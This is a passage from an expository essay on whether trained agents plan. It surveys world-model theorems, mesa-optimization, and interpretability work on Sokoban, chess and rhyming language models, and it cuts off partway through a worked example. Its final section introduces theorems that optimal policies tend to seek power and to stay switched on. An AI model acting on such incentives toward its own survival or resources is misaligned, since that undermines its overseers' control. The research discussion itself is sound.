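It fits the ordinary use of the word "plan" better to say that she did not plan, because she compared no consequences when she moved. She could have planned but did not need to. By contrast, the agent in *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) plans in the computational sense, and one can watch it do so. It usually takes 19 imaginary steps in a learned model before each real one, and nobody programmed how it should use them. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, it solved 94.5 per cent of levels, compared with 56.7 per cent for the same learning method without the model.

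It is hard to establish that no comparison took place. The player's brain may run through continuations without her noticing, and researchers have reported signs of look-ahead inside a chess network that makes only a single pass. The program of Ruoss and colleagues also compares some 30 values before each move, although it need not work out anything about the future at that moment to produce them. The claim that the player did not plan is therefore a claim about her brain, and her speed and her own report support it only weakly.

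One could say that the player planned to some degree, less than a player who calculates and more than one who recites a memorised opening. This seems right, but it needs a scale. Two possible scales are the amount of computation at decision time and the range of changes to which an agent adapts. These can rank agents differently, because an agent may search for a long time with an outdated model and adapt to nothing. Even the range of changes doesn't put agents in a single order, as the successor representation and the one-step planner show. It would be more useful to describe which changes the player could handle immediately, such as an unusual opening, and which would make her stop and think.

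**One answer is that the planning took place during training.** This is somewhat plausible for the network of Ruoss and colleagues, because Stockfish did thousands of days of searching and the network learned from the results. For the player, the planning would lie in the years in which she worked through positions slowly. But training need not involve planning, as the self-play of Miłosz and colleagues shows, even though their starting network had learned from searches. Both cases also differ from the table for the locked door, where value iteration had worked out each entry before the agent used it. Stockfish never searched most of the positions that the network meets in its games, and the player had never studied the position in front of her. This answer therefore supports at most the claim that she learned from earlier planning how to choose such moves, not that anyone had planned this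 one.

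## What broad competence implies about an agent's insides

A table for the locked door serves a single goal. An agent told to visit A twice before going through the door needs a different table, and each further instruction adds another. An agent that can follow many instructions in the same world seems to need something more compact, such as knowledge of how the world works, from which it could derive its actions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected this idea in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise from sensing and reacting alone. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent with a wide enough range of goals must have a model in at least one sense. Anyone who can set its goals can work out the transition probabilities of its world from its choices.

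### An agent that takes instructions

The setting is an MDP without rewards or a discount factor. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. Its policy maps a goal and the history so far to an action.

The locked door example doesn't meet one of these conditions, because once the agent picks up the key, it can never lose it. Suppose instead that one step after the agent goes through the door, it is back in B and the key is back in A. The agent can then get from any of the four states to any other.

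A basic goal specifies a set of states, or of states combined with actions, and whether the agent must reach one of them now, on the next step, or eventually. Basic goals can form a sequence. For example, getting the key, going through the door and getting the key again is a sequence of depth three. A goal can also join several sequences with "or", in which case the agent achieves it by completing any of them.

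The agent does not have to be optimal. The theorem assumes a failure rate δ such that, for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best policy achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. The policy then determines an estimate p̂ of every transition probability p, with

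|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For any δ below 1, the error shrinks towards zero as n grows. Even an agent that does rather badly at very long goals must therefore carry accurate information about its world. The bound is less informative about rare events. When p = 0.001, n = 101 and δ = 0, the bound is about 0.0045, more than four times p, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

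### Recovering one probability

The proof is a procedure for inferring a probability from the agent's choices. Suppose the lock is stiff, so that pushing the door with the key opens it only 35 per cent of the time. An investigator who does not know this figure starts the agent in B without the key and gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- go left now, and then have the door open on at most k of the first ten pushes with the key; or
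- go right now, and then have it open on more than k of them.

The first move doesn't affect the lock and only commits the agent to one alternative. Either way, the agent must then fetch the key whenever it doesn't have it and push the door until it has made ten attempts. The chance of exactly r openings is 10!/(r!(10 − r)!) × 0.35ʳ × 0.65¹⁰⁻ʳ, so the alternatives have these chances of success.

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | Best first move |
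|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 | 0.987 | right |
| 1 | 0.086 | 0.914 | right |
| 2 | 0.262 | 0.738 | right |
| 3 | 0.514 | 0.486 | left |
| 4 | 0.751 | 0.249 | left |

Left is still best for every larger k. The investigator raises k from 0 until the agent changes from right to left, then divides that k by the number of attempts. With ten attempts, an optimal agent changes at k = 3, so the estimate is 0.3, which is 0.05 too low. Ten attempts correspond to a goal of depth 21, for which the error bound is 0.15. With 100 attempts, an optimal agent changes at k = 35 and the estimate is exact, though the bound guarantees only an error below 0.05.

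If δ is 0.1, the agent may choose either way at k = 3, because 0.486 is more than 90 per cent of 0.514. It might then not change until k = 4, which would give an estimate of 0.4. At every other k, one alternative is so much better that the agent has to choose it.

The investigator can repeat this for each state, action and next state to obtain the whole transition function without looking inside the agent. The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to a certain depth, but the proof uses only either-or goals of this kind.

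Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. In one set of tests, with goals of depth up to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the procedure still worked when the average failure rate was fairly low. Each agent computed its choices from an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover such a model from choices alone. It does not show that agents without an explicit model acquire a hidden one.

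The result depends on goals that take several steps. An agent whose goals all concern the next step only has to pick the action most likely to reach the target, however likely that is. If all actions lead to the target with the same probability, every choice is optimal, whether that probability is 1 per cent or 99. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent always chooses optimally, its choices place no limits on any single transition probability.

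An earlier theorem concerned agents that must cope with changes to the world instead of new goals. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that can do this for a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. Transition probabilities do not always contain this causal information. Suppose a lamp above the door is lit exactly when the lock is free. The agent can plan perfectly well without knowing whether the lock switches the lamp or the lamp's circuit releases the lock. But if somebody cuts the wire to the lamp, the agent needs to know which is true to predict whether the lock will still release.

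### Whether a table could pass

All of this is compatible with an agent that only looks things up. A table with one row for each k from 0 to 10, with "right" in the first three rows and "left" in the other eight, gives the same first moves as any optimal agent. The investigator can get the estimate of 0.3 from it in the usual way. The rows contain information about the lock, but nothing in the table calculates a probability or compares two alternatives. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

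They also conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents". This is right in the sense that any training method that produces such an agent has to get the information about the world into it somehow. But the agent need not keep that information in a separate component that a search could consult, so the conclusion is doubtful if "model" means such a component.

An older result, the good regulator theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), supports an even weaker conclusion. Richens and colleagues argue that it shows only, under strong assumptions, that the controller's policy is deterministic, which is true even of an agent that always goes left. People nonetheless often cite the theorem as proof that any successful controller must be a model of what it controls.

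A table that covered every goal would be impractically large. The door problem has eight combinations of state and action, so a basic goal could use any of 256 sets of these combinations. Even with a single time condition, there are about 16.8 million sequences of three basic goals. Because "or" can join any selection of these sequences, there are about 2^16,800,000 goals of depth three, a number with about five million digits. But the proof needs only about 350 either-or goals to cover the whole door problem with ten attempts per transition, and a table of the first moves for these would fit on a few pages. Size is therefore an argument against a lookup table only if the agent can actually follow an enormous variety of instructions.

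In the same example, the best first moves for one to ten attempts fill a table of 65 rows, but an agent that has to be smaller can replace the table with one rule: with n attempts, go left if k + ½ is at least 0.35n. The figure 0.35 is now explicit, and 0.35n predicts the number of openings to expect. Compression has turned information scattered across the table into something like a small model. The agent still does not search through sequences of actions, because it only compares two numbers, then fetches the key and pushes.

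### Chance, hidden facts and memory

Two 2026 papers relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below ½. An agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always gets at least half of the best possible chance, so with a larger δ its choices might reveal nothing. Another proof in the paper needs only goals with two sequences joined by "or", so the agent must be competent at far fewer goals.

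The extension to hidden states shows especially clearly how little planning the theorem requires. In that proof, an optimal agent chooses its first move according to the goal and then moves at random. It has no deadline, so it eventually makes every attempt the goal requires. Cifuentes remarks that the only "reasoning" comes at the first step and that a penalty for delay might make the result false.

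A low failure rate on average is enough for Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. In this version, each test is a bet on what the agent will observe after a given sequence of actions. Suppose one side of the bet wins with probability ½ + m, and the agent backs the other side with probability w. Its chance of winning then falls short of the best possible chance by the fraction

δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

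If the better side wins 70 per cent of the time, m is 0.2, and an agent that falls short by 5 per cent backs the wrong side about 9 per cent of the time. When m is close to zero, the agent can bet either way and do almost equally well, so only tests with a clear favourite provide much information.

Nayebi uses such bets to derive a result about memory. In the earlier example, the agent cannot see whether it has the key. If the lock works perfectly, an agent in B that must bet on whether the door would open should bet "no" at the start and "yes" after a visit to A. If its memory is in the same state in both cases, it must bet the same way and will be wrong half the time on average. A low failure rate on these bets therefore requires a memory that separates the two cases.

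The theorem still does not imply that the agent searches. Nayebi counts any internal mechanism that is sufficient to determine the probabilities as a predictive world model, so a stored list of them would qualify. Nayebi also points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

### The agent structure problem

Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, discussed what a theorem answering this might look like, but had not proved one. It would show that a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states very likely has an internal world model and a search process, with a probability that approaches 1 as, for instance, the system gets larger. Alex Altair (2024), in *Towards a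 formalization of the agent structure problem*, asked under which conditions the implication holds and whether those conditions occur naturally, but the team Altair led ran out of time to find and prove a theorem. *Agent structure problem*, a short history of the question, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture", meaning that nobody has yet stated it precisely enough to prove or refute.

For agents that take a wide range of explicit goals, the theorems of 2025 and 2026 prove a version of the conclusion's first half, that the agent has a world model. That it also has a search process is still a conjecture.

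A large enough lookup table is an exception to the conjecture, so most versions of it need some limit on the system's size. *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* applies this reasoning to trained networks. An infinite table could imitate an agent perfectly, but a network has limited memory and training data, so shallow pattern-matching should fail wherever the network cannot find good actions by interpolating between the examples it has seen.

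It is also unclear what would count as having a model and a search. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Alex Flint (2022) considered an agent whose modelling and planning are both gradient descent, a procedure that makes many small corrections. Such an agent could alternate between correcting its model and correcting its plan, so that its search never used a finished model. An investigator looking for a separate model and a separate search might then find neither.

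### Compression and variety

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al.) gives two main reasons to expect that training will sometimes produce a searching network. The first is compression. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure with an objective can be much simpler than a collection of rules that produces the same actions, as minimax is simpler than a full table for tic-tac-toe. The second is generalisation. A search can find an action for a situation that never came up in training, as the planner did when it started in cell C.

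They illustrated the effect of variety with a simple model. Training has a total effort P to spend on N kinds of task. It spends x on a general ability to search, which contributes f(x) to every task, and divides the rest among rules for particular kinds. The result on each task is

(P − x)/N + f(x)

For example, let P be 100 and f(x) be √x. The best x is then N²/4, up to the maximum of 100. With two kinds of task it is 1, with ten it is 25, and with twenty it is 100, which means all the effort should go into search.

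In the model, effort spent on rules for one kind of task is useless for the others, but many rules help with more than one kind. "Don't give away pieces for nothing" is good advice in nearly every chess position. Chapman's block-stacking program is a more extreme case because it handles great variety without planning, although it does only one kind of task and had a human designer who understood it.

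### The case for many shallow heuristics

A network could also be competent because it has a great many heuristics, each of which recognises some feature of the situation and favours certain actions. One reason to expect this is that most networks perform a fixed number of steps for each action, and any search has to fit into them. The two universal plans of Jonsson and Backstrom illustrate that a limit on memory favours search, while a limit on time favours stored answers. Hubinger and colleagues themselves expected that penalising long computations would make learned search less likely. On the problems that the circuit lower bounds cover, neither approach can be both small and fast.

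Another reason is that training proceeds by small corrections and tends to keep those that improve results at once. A heuristic that helps in one situation out of ten improves results as soon as it exists, whereas a search is of little use until the agent has a model, a way to compare outcomes and a way to act on the comparison. But training could assemble a search from parts that are each useful on their own, which weakens this argument. Looking a single step ahead can already help, and so can a prediction that no search uses.

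The results from the chess networks do not establish whether the networks use heuristics or search. The puzzle results of Ruoss and colleagues rule out a plain list of remembered positions, but either heuristics that apply to many positions or a short search inside the network could produce the same scores. The weak play in Horde by the network of Mészáros and colleagues is equally consistent with heuristics learned for ordinary chess and with a search that still uses the objective of ordinary chess.

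The two explanations are also compatible. A trained network could use heuristics for most decisions and look a few steps ahead where the heuristics conflict. AlphaZero combines the two in a similar way, using learned judgements to guide its search.

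## What has been found inside trained networks

Moves alone may not reveal whether a network searches, so some researchers study the computation that produces the moves. They can read every weight of a trained network and every number it calculates, but they still have to work out what the numbers represent. They have come closest with a small network that plays a box-pushing puzzle. They know less about chess networks and even less about language models.

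### What would count as evidence

Planning as computation should leave three traces. First, before the network acts, its activations (the numbers it calculates between input and output) should represent actions it will take later. Second, this representation should form step by step and change if an early version of the plan would not work. Third, if an experimenter alters the representation, the network's behaviour should change to match.

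A representation of future actions is weak evidence of planning by itself, because even the table for the locked door contains one. An agent in B without the key will next use the rows for A and for B with the key, and an observer can read both in advance. But the agent doesn't construct those rows while it waits, and if somebody rewrote the row for A, it would still go left to A. A planner that came to expect it could never leave A would have no reason to go there.

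A network might have a plan without having chosen it from several. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans only if it evaluates its plans by predicting their consequences, but do not require a separate model to make these predictions.

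The main tools are probes, patching and steering. A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a particular fact from a weighted sum of a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Activation patching and steering test whether the network uses it. In patching, the experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. In steering, the experimenter adds numbers, often taken from a probe's weights, to the activations so that they represent a different plan.

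### Outward marks of planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a small grid with walls and must push four boxes onto four targets. It cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban from reward alone, without giving it a model of the game or a search procedure. The network is recurrent, so it carries some activations over from one step to the next. These activations form a grid that matches the board. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

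Guez and colleagues called their approach behaviourist, and looked for three outward marks of planning.

- **Learning from little data.** After practising on only 10,000 levels, the network did 6.5 percentage points worse on new levels than on familiar ones. A smaller version did 33.5 points worse.
- **Generalisation.** The network had trained with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5 per cent with seven.
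- **Use of extra time.** When the experimenters made the agent stand still for a few steps at the start, it solved about 5 per cent more levels of medium difficulty.

The fully trained network solved 99 per cent of new levels. An agent with a built-in learned simulator solved 84 per cent, and a network whose design imitates value iteration solved 56 per cent.

Good heuristics could explain why the agent learned from little data and generalised, as they might explain how the chess networks solved unfamiliar puzzles. Heuristics less easily explain why standing still helped, since the board does not change while the agent waits and repeating a lookup gives the same answer. But a recurrent network might need several passes to carry information from one side of the board to the other before it applies a heuristic. Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network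 that imitates a planner almost perfectly, and they preferred not to let the answer depend on the network's inner workings. Their results are therefore evidence of planning as behaviour. Their network was also a good one for later researchers to examine internally.

### A plan in the form of a map

Bush and colleagues trained a network of the same design, which solved 97.3 per cent of new levels. They guessed that it stores two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either value is "never" if the agent will not do this again. Both facts depend on what the agent does later in the episode, so a probe that finds them early is detecting a prediction of the agent's behaviour.

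Because "never" is correct for most squares, a probe that always predicted it would be right most of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. A perfect score is 1. In the network's second layer, the scores were between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions of box movement, and between 0.82 and 0.83 for those of the agent's own movement. Probes given only what stood on the square scored 0 for three of the directions and at most 0.31 for the fourth.

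The network seems to store its plan as a map, with an arrow on each square that matters, rather than as a list of upcoming actions. Probes for the next action, the one after it, and so on up to the tenth did only slightly better than probes given only the board.

Such a map is a small table, since it gives a direction for each place and the agent only has to follow the directions. Unlike the table for the locked door, this one did not exist before the agent saw the level. The network computes it anew each time, much as value iteration computes a policy from the rules of a problem.

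Bush and colleagues applied their probes after each pass through the layers and saw the map form. Chains of arrows, often several at once, grew forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met. In some hand-made levels, the map first showed a box going down a corridor where the agent could not get behind it to push, and a few passes later showed a longer route that worked. In others, the map first showed two boxes going to the same target, then changed the route of one. These are chosen examples, so they do not show how often such corrections happen. Over 1,000 episodes, however, the map became more accurate on average during five steps of forced waiting.

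One experiment measured how far ahead the network could look in a given time. In each level, one box and target were at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target were at the far end. The obvious first move, pushing the near box onto the near target, permanently blocks the corridor. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no waiting steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, and one, two and three steps when it was 6, 10 and 14 squares long. We would expect this if information about the far end travels back towards the entrance at a limited speed, as the door's value travelled back one state per sweep in value iteration. A stored rule such as "never block a corridor" would not obviously need more time for a longer corridor.

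### Changing the map

To test whether the agent follows its map, Bush and colleagues made 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Without intervention, the agent chose the short route. They then added the pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route and the pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random patterns of about the same strength.

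| Layer altered | Agent's path: probe patterns | Agent's path: random patterns | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The map clearly affects behaviour, but an agent that simply followed the arrow on its current square would also pass much of this test. A version of the corridor experiment is more informative. Without time to wait, the agent solved none of 200 such levels. Bush and colleagues then added one arrow on the target at the corridor's entrance, indicating that the agent would later step there. When they added it in the second layer, the agent usually pushed the first box out of the way and solved the level. Changing a later step of the plan had changed the first push, whereas changing a later row of a lookup table would not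 affect an earlier action.

The agent could also cope with some changes to the board. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the map soon showed another. When a wall disappeared and opened a shortcut, the agent took it in three of the five illustrated levels. In the other two it kept to the longer route, as Dyna-Q did in Sutton and Barto's maze. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network treats some routes as finished and stops working on them.

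Taufeeque and colleagues, working independently on a similar network, found that a probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. They could steer a box in a chosen direction in 49.3 per cent of cases, and in at least one of the three alternative directions in 82.5 per cent. Many of the failures were pushes that would have trapped the box, so the network may have evaluated the new plan and rejected it. But the experimenters had altered only one square, and the failures might equally have occurred because the rest of the map still contradicted the change.

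The agent also sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level. During these circles, the map changed 60 per cent faster than at other times. When given an action that did nothing and carried a smaller penalty, the agent used it for part of the time it would have spent walking, and the total length of the circles stayed the same. The agent thus seems to pace to gain time before a push it cannot undo. Training produced this behaviour even though each step carried a small penalty.

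### How the arrows spread

A probe can show that a map exists inside a network, but not how the network produces it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of that process in the network's weights. They found that 59 of the 96 grids of numbers that make up the network's memory hold pieces of the plan directly. In one, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will move right. When they erased what these 59 grids had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 per cent, and erasing 37 chosen at random from the 59 reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

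The map then arises roughly as follows.

1. When the network sees the board, one set of weights places the first arrows next to boxes and targets.
2. Other weights copy each arrow to the next square in its direction, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Weaker weights allow a chain to turn a corner, so the network prefers to go straight on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The weights that extend a chain also carry these numbers back along it, which erases its last few arrows and lets another route take over.
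4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each reduces the other, and the stronger one soon wins.

Suppose, to simplify, that chains grow by one square per pass. A box stands on square 1 of an empty row and its target is on square 7, so the plan needs an arrow to the right on each of squares 1 to 6. The first arrows appear on squares 1 and 6. After one pass there are arrows on 1, 2, 5 and 6, and after two passes the chain is complete. A chain that grew only from the box would need five passes. If there is a wall on square 4, an arrow to the right on square 3 is impossible, and the negative number there spreads back to squares 2 and 1. This weakens "right" on the box's square until some other direction, perhaps "down", is stronger.

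The weights in the second step contain a small part of a model of the game, which is that a box pushed to the right moves one square to the right. The network learned this without being given it, and uses it in building the plan. The theorems about agents with many goals could not show that an agent uses such information to plan.

It is less clear whether the network compares alternatives. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search. They could not find any number that represented the value of a whole plan, and the extra time a level required was unrelated to the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. In the 2025 study, when a level had two equally good routes, both appeared on the map at once, and the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within a few steps. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections through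 which the two directions weaken each other, both routes stayed. The network therefore represents alternatives and selects one.

The selection works more like a race than a comparison of scores. A short route usually wins because its two ends meet sooner, although the numbers on the map do not measure a route's length. The experimenters exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They nevertheless argue that the network is a mesa-optimizer, the kind of learned optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues had warned about, with the map serving as something like a value function. The definition of a mesa-optimizer requires an explicitly represented objective, and a preference that exists only in the timing of a process fits it rather loosely. There is a better case for calling the network a planner, because it works out where pushes would take the boxes, drops routes that fail,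 and acts on the route that remains.

One could still describe each of these weights as a heuristic, such as "a box that arrives here moving right will probably continue to the right". Each covers only neighbouring squares, and they amount to a search only when applied repeatedly to the same board. This supports the suggestion that training could build a search from parts that are useful on their own, and it makes the distinction between heuristics and search less sharp than it first appeared.

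The network's design may have made this unusually easy to learn, since its memory has the same layout as the board and every move affects only neighbouring squares. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of weights in four more networks, so the result does not depend on a single training run. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary results for a network of 24 blocks with no recurrence. In that network, probes for box movements became more accurate up to about the tenth block and probes for the agent's movements up to about the sixteenth, as if the network first planned the pushes and then its own steps. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

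### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a harder test, because a move can affect distant parts of the board and an opponent chooses every second move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the Leela Chess Zero network as it chose moves in a single pass, without its usual search. They used tactical puzzles that have one best line of play and are difficult to judge without considering later moves. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test which squares matter for a decision.

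They provided three lines of evidence.

- **Patching.** They copied the activations of one square at a time from a run on a slightly altered position, and measured how much this reduced the odds that the network gave to the correct first move. The squares to which later moves of the best line would lead had unusually large effects.
- **Blocking a connection.** A transformer passes information between squares through connections called attention. Removing a single one of these connections, which carried information from the destination of a later move to that of the first, also had an outsized effect.
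- **Probing.** A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

The probe shows that the network represents a future move, and the patching and blocking show that this representation affects its present move. These experiments do not show the network building a plan gradually, as can be seen in Sokoban. Jenner and colleagues say they do not know what algorithm the network uses. They also say they looked at only a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several.

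Stored patterns could explain part of this. In a smothered mate, for example, a player sacrifices the queen next to the enemy king so that a knight can deliver mate. Someone who has learned this pattern sees both moves at once, and a network could likewise have stored both destinations in one pattern. Interfering with the second destination would then disrupt recognition of the whole pattern and make the first move less likely. The effect of blocking the connection suggests that information about the later move helps to produce the first, but it does not establish whether the network calculated the later move or recognised it.

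Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to board states up to seven moves ahead and found similar mechanisms at different distances. Cruz also found evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. A stored pattern seven moves long would have to be very specific, so stored patterns are a less plausible explanation for look-ahead at that distance. But the look-ahead varied greatly with the position, so the network does not calculate seven moves deep every time it plays.

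Even where look-ahead occurs, it may not determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined "forgotten" puzzles, in which the correct move emerges partway through the network but does not survive to the output. The study repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on these puzzles to find out whether the look-ahead had failed or been overridden. It concludes that learned priors, roughly the network's tendencies to favour certain moves, override the look-ahead. In such positions, the network does not meet the requirement that the comparison of consequences determine the action. Behavioural tests can miss this, because an observer who saw only the wrong move would conclude that the network had not found the right one.

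The findings about Leela also make look-ahead more plausible in the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues, but they do not establish it, because the two networks were trained on targets from different sources.

### Words chosen in advance

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training rewards it for predicting the next token. Rhyme is a convenient test of whether it nonetheless plans ahead, because a line that must end in a certain sound is easier to write if its last word is chosen first.

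In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line mentioned a carrot and ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activation that they could link to particular concepts. At the end of the first line, before the model began the second, they found active features for "rabbit" and for another possible rhyme, "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a "green" feature, it wrote a line that led up to "green".

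The model therefore represented a word several steps before writing it, and changing this representation changed both that word and the words before it. That is good evidence that the ending guided the line. There is much less evidence that the model built up a plan or compared possible lines. It could have retrieved "rabbit" without any look-ahead, through stored associations with carrots and the sound of "grab it", and then written a line leading to that word. Taufeeque and colleagues add that explanations of this kind hold for the particular prompt studied, whereas an analysis of the weights applies to every input.

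Other experiments suggest that such planning may not be general. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) considered two reasons why activations at one word might contain information about later words. The model might compute that information because it will be useful later, or the information it uses to predict the next word might also happen to help with later ones. They trained models with no incentive to prepare for later words and compared them with normally trained models. The models without this incentive did clearly worse on an artificial task designed to reward preparation, but only slightly worse on ordinary text, although the gap was greater for larger models. A probe that reads future words from a language model's activations may therefore be detecting a by-product of predicting the next word.

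Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on the turns that taxis took through New York. The models nearly always proposed legal turns and could find routes between places. But the street map implied by their answers contained streets that do not exist, and their performance got worse when the experimenters forced detours. This behavioural result fits a collection of local rules about which turn usually follows which better than it fits a search over a correct map.

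Transformers can nevertheless learn to search when the problem is small enough. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to find the path from the root of a small tree to a given goal, and traced how it did so. The transformer worked backwards from the goal, climbing about one branch per layer. The number of layers limits how far such a process can go in one pass, much as waiting time limited the Sokoban agent in long corridors.

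Many recent language models get around this limit by writing out their reasoning before they answer. Each token they write becomes part of the input for the next pass, so they can list options, work out the consequences and revise their choices. Bush and colleagues compare their agent's revised plans with the self-corrections of DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reward. This text is a plan that anyone can read as it is written. It may not guide the answer, though, since a model might write down reasons for an answer it would have given anyway. To find out, an experimenter would have to alter the text and see whether the answer changes to match, as with the arrows in Sokoban.

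### Between the table and the planner

The evidence is very uneven across the networks, as the following comparison shows.

| Network | Represents future actions | Builds the plan step by step | Behaviour follows an altered plan | Could stored heuristics explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, from outside (Guez and colleagues) | no test | suggested by the gain from waiting | no test | largely |
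| Sokoban, from inside (Bush and colleagues; both studies by Taufeeque and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes | only as the parts of a search |
| Chess (Jenner and colleagues; Cruz) | yes | unknown | yes, in selected positions | in part |
| Rhymes (Lindsey and colleagues) | yes, one word | unknown | yes | for the choice of word |

The Sokoban network refutes the claim that an agent trained only by reward, with no model and no search procedure, must be merely a store of responses. It does not show that other trained agents plan. Researchers have concentrated on cases where planning seemed likely, such as a puzzle in which hasty moves can lead to failure and chess positions selected because they require foresight. Their methods also favour finding plans in expected forms, because a probe can detect only what someone thought to look for and would miss a plan stored in another form.

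It may also be wrong to classify a whole network as either a lookup table or a planner. In levels with a 14-square corridor, the Sokoban agent normally pushes the nearest box onto the nearest target and gets stuck, as it would if it followed a simple stored rule. If it first waits a few steps, the same weights produce a map that reaches the far end of the corridor, and the agent pushes the box aside.

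## What theorems about optimal policies say about subgoals

Researchers have found plans inside only a few networks, most of them small. Another approach ignores the agent's internals and studies what the best policies for many different goals have in common. If nearly all of these policies involve staying switched on, for instance, we might expect any agent that acts optimally to do so, whether it searches, follows heuristics or looks up its actions in a table.

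In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed what they call the first formal theory of such tendencies. Alexander Turner posted an early version in December 2019. He and his co-authors then generalised the theorems and presented the final version at NeurIPS in 2021, the date later writers usually give. An older argument by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares assumed that what an agent values depends on resources. Turner and colleagues assume only a finite MDP and try to derive the usefulness of survival and resources from its structure.

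### POWER and optimality probability

In their version of an MDP, rewards belong to states, so R(s) is what the agent gets for each step it spends in s. They consider a probability distribution over many possible reward functions. In the simplest one, every state independently gets a random reward between 0 and 1. The POWER of a state, in capitals to separate it from the everyday word, is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[v∗(s) − R(s)]

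where v∗(s) is the optimal value of s under one reward function, counting the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step. POWER therefore measures how well an agent starting in s could do, averaged over the goals it might have.

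One action is more POWER-seeking than another if it leads to states with higher expected POWER. An action's optimality probability is the chance that it is optimal for a reward function drawn from the distribution.

*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal account of the theory, illustrates both ideas with a small game. At the start, an agent can take some candy or wait. If it takes the candy, it stays in that state forever. If it waits, it then chooses between a chocolate bar and hugging a friend, and either choice is also final.

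The candy state has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent has no choices left and a random reward between 0 and 1 averages 1/2. The waiting state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards. Waiting therefore seeks more POWER, whatever the discount factor.

Waiting is optimal if

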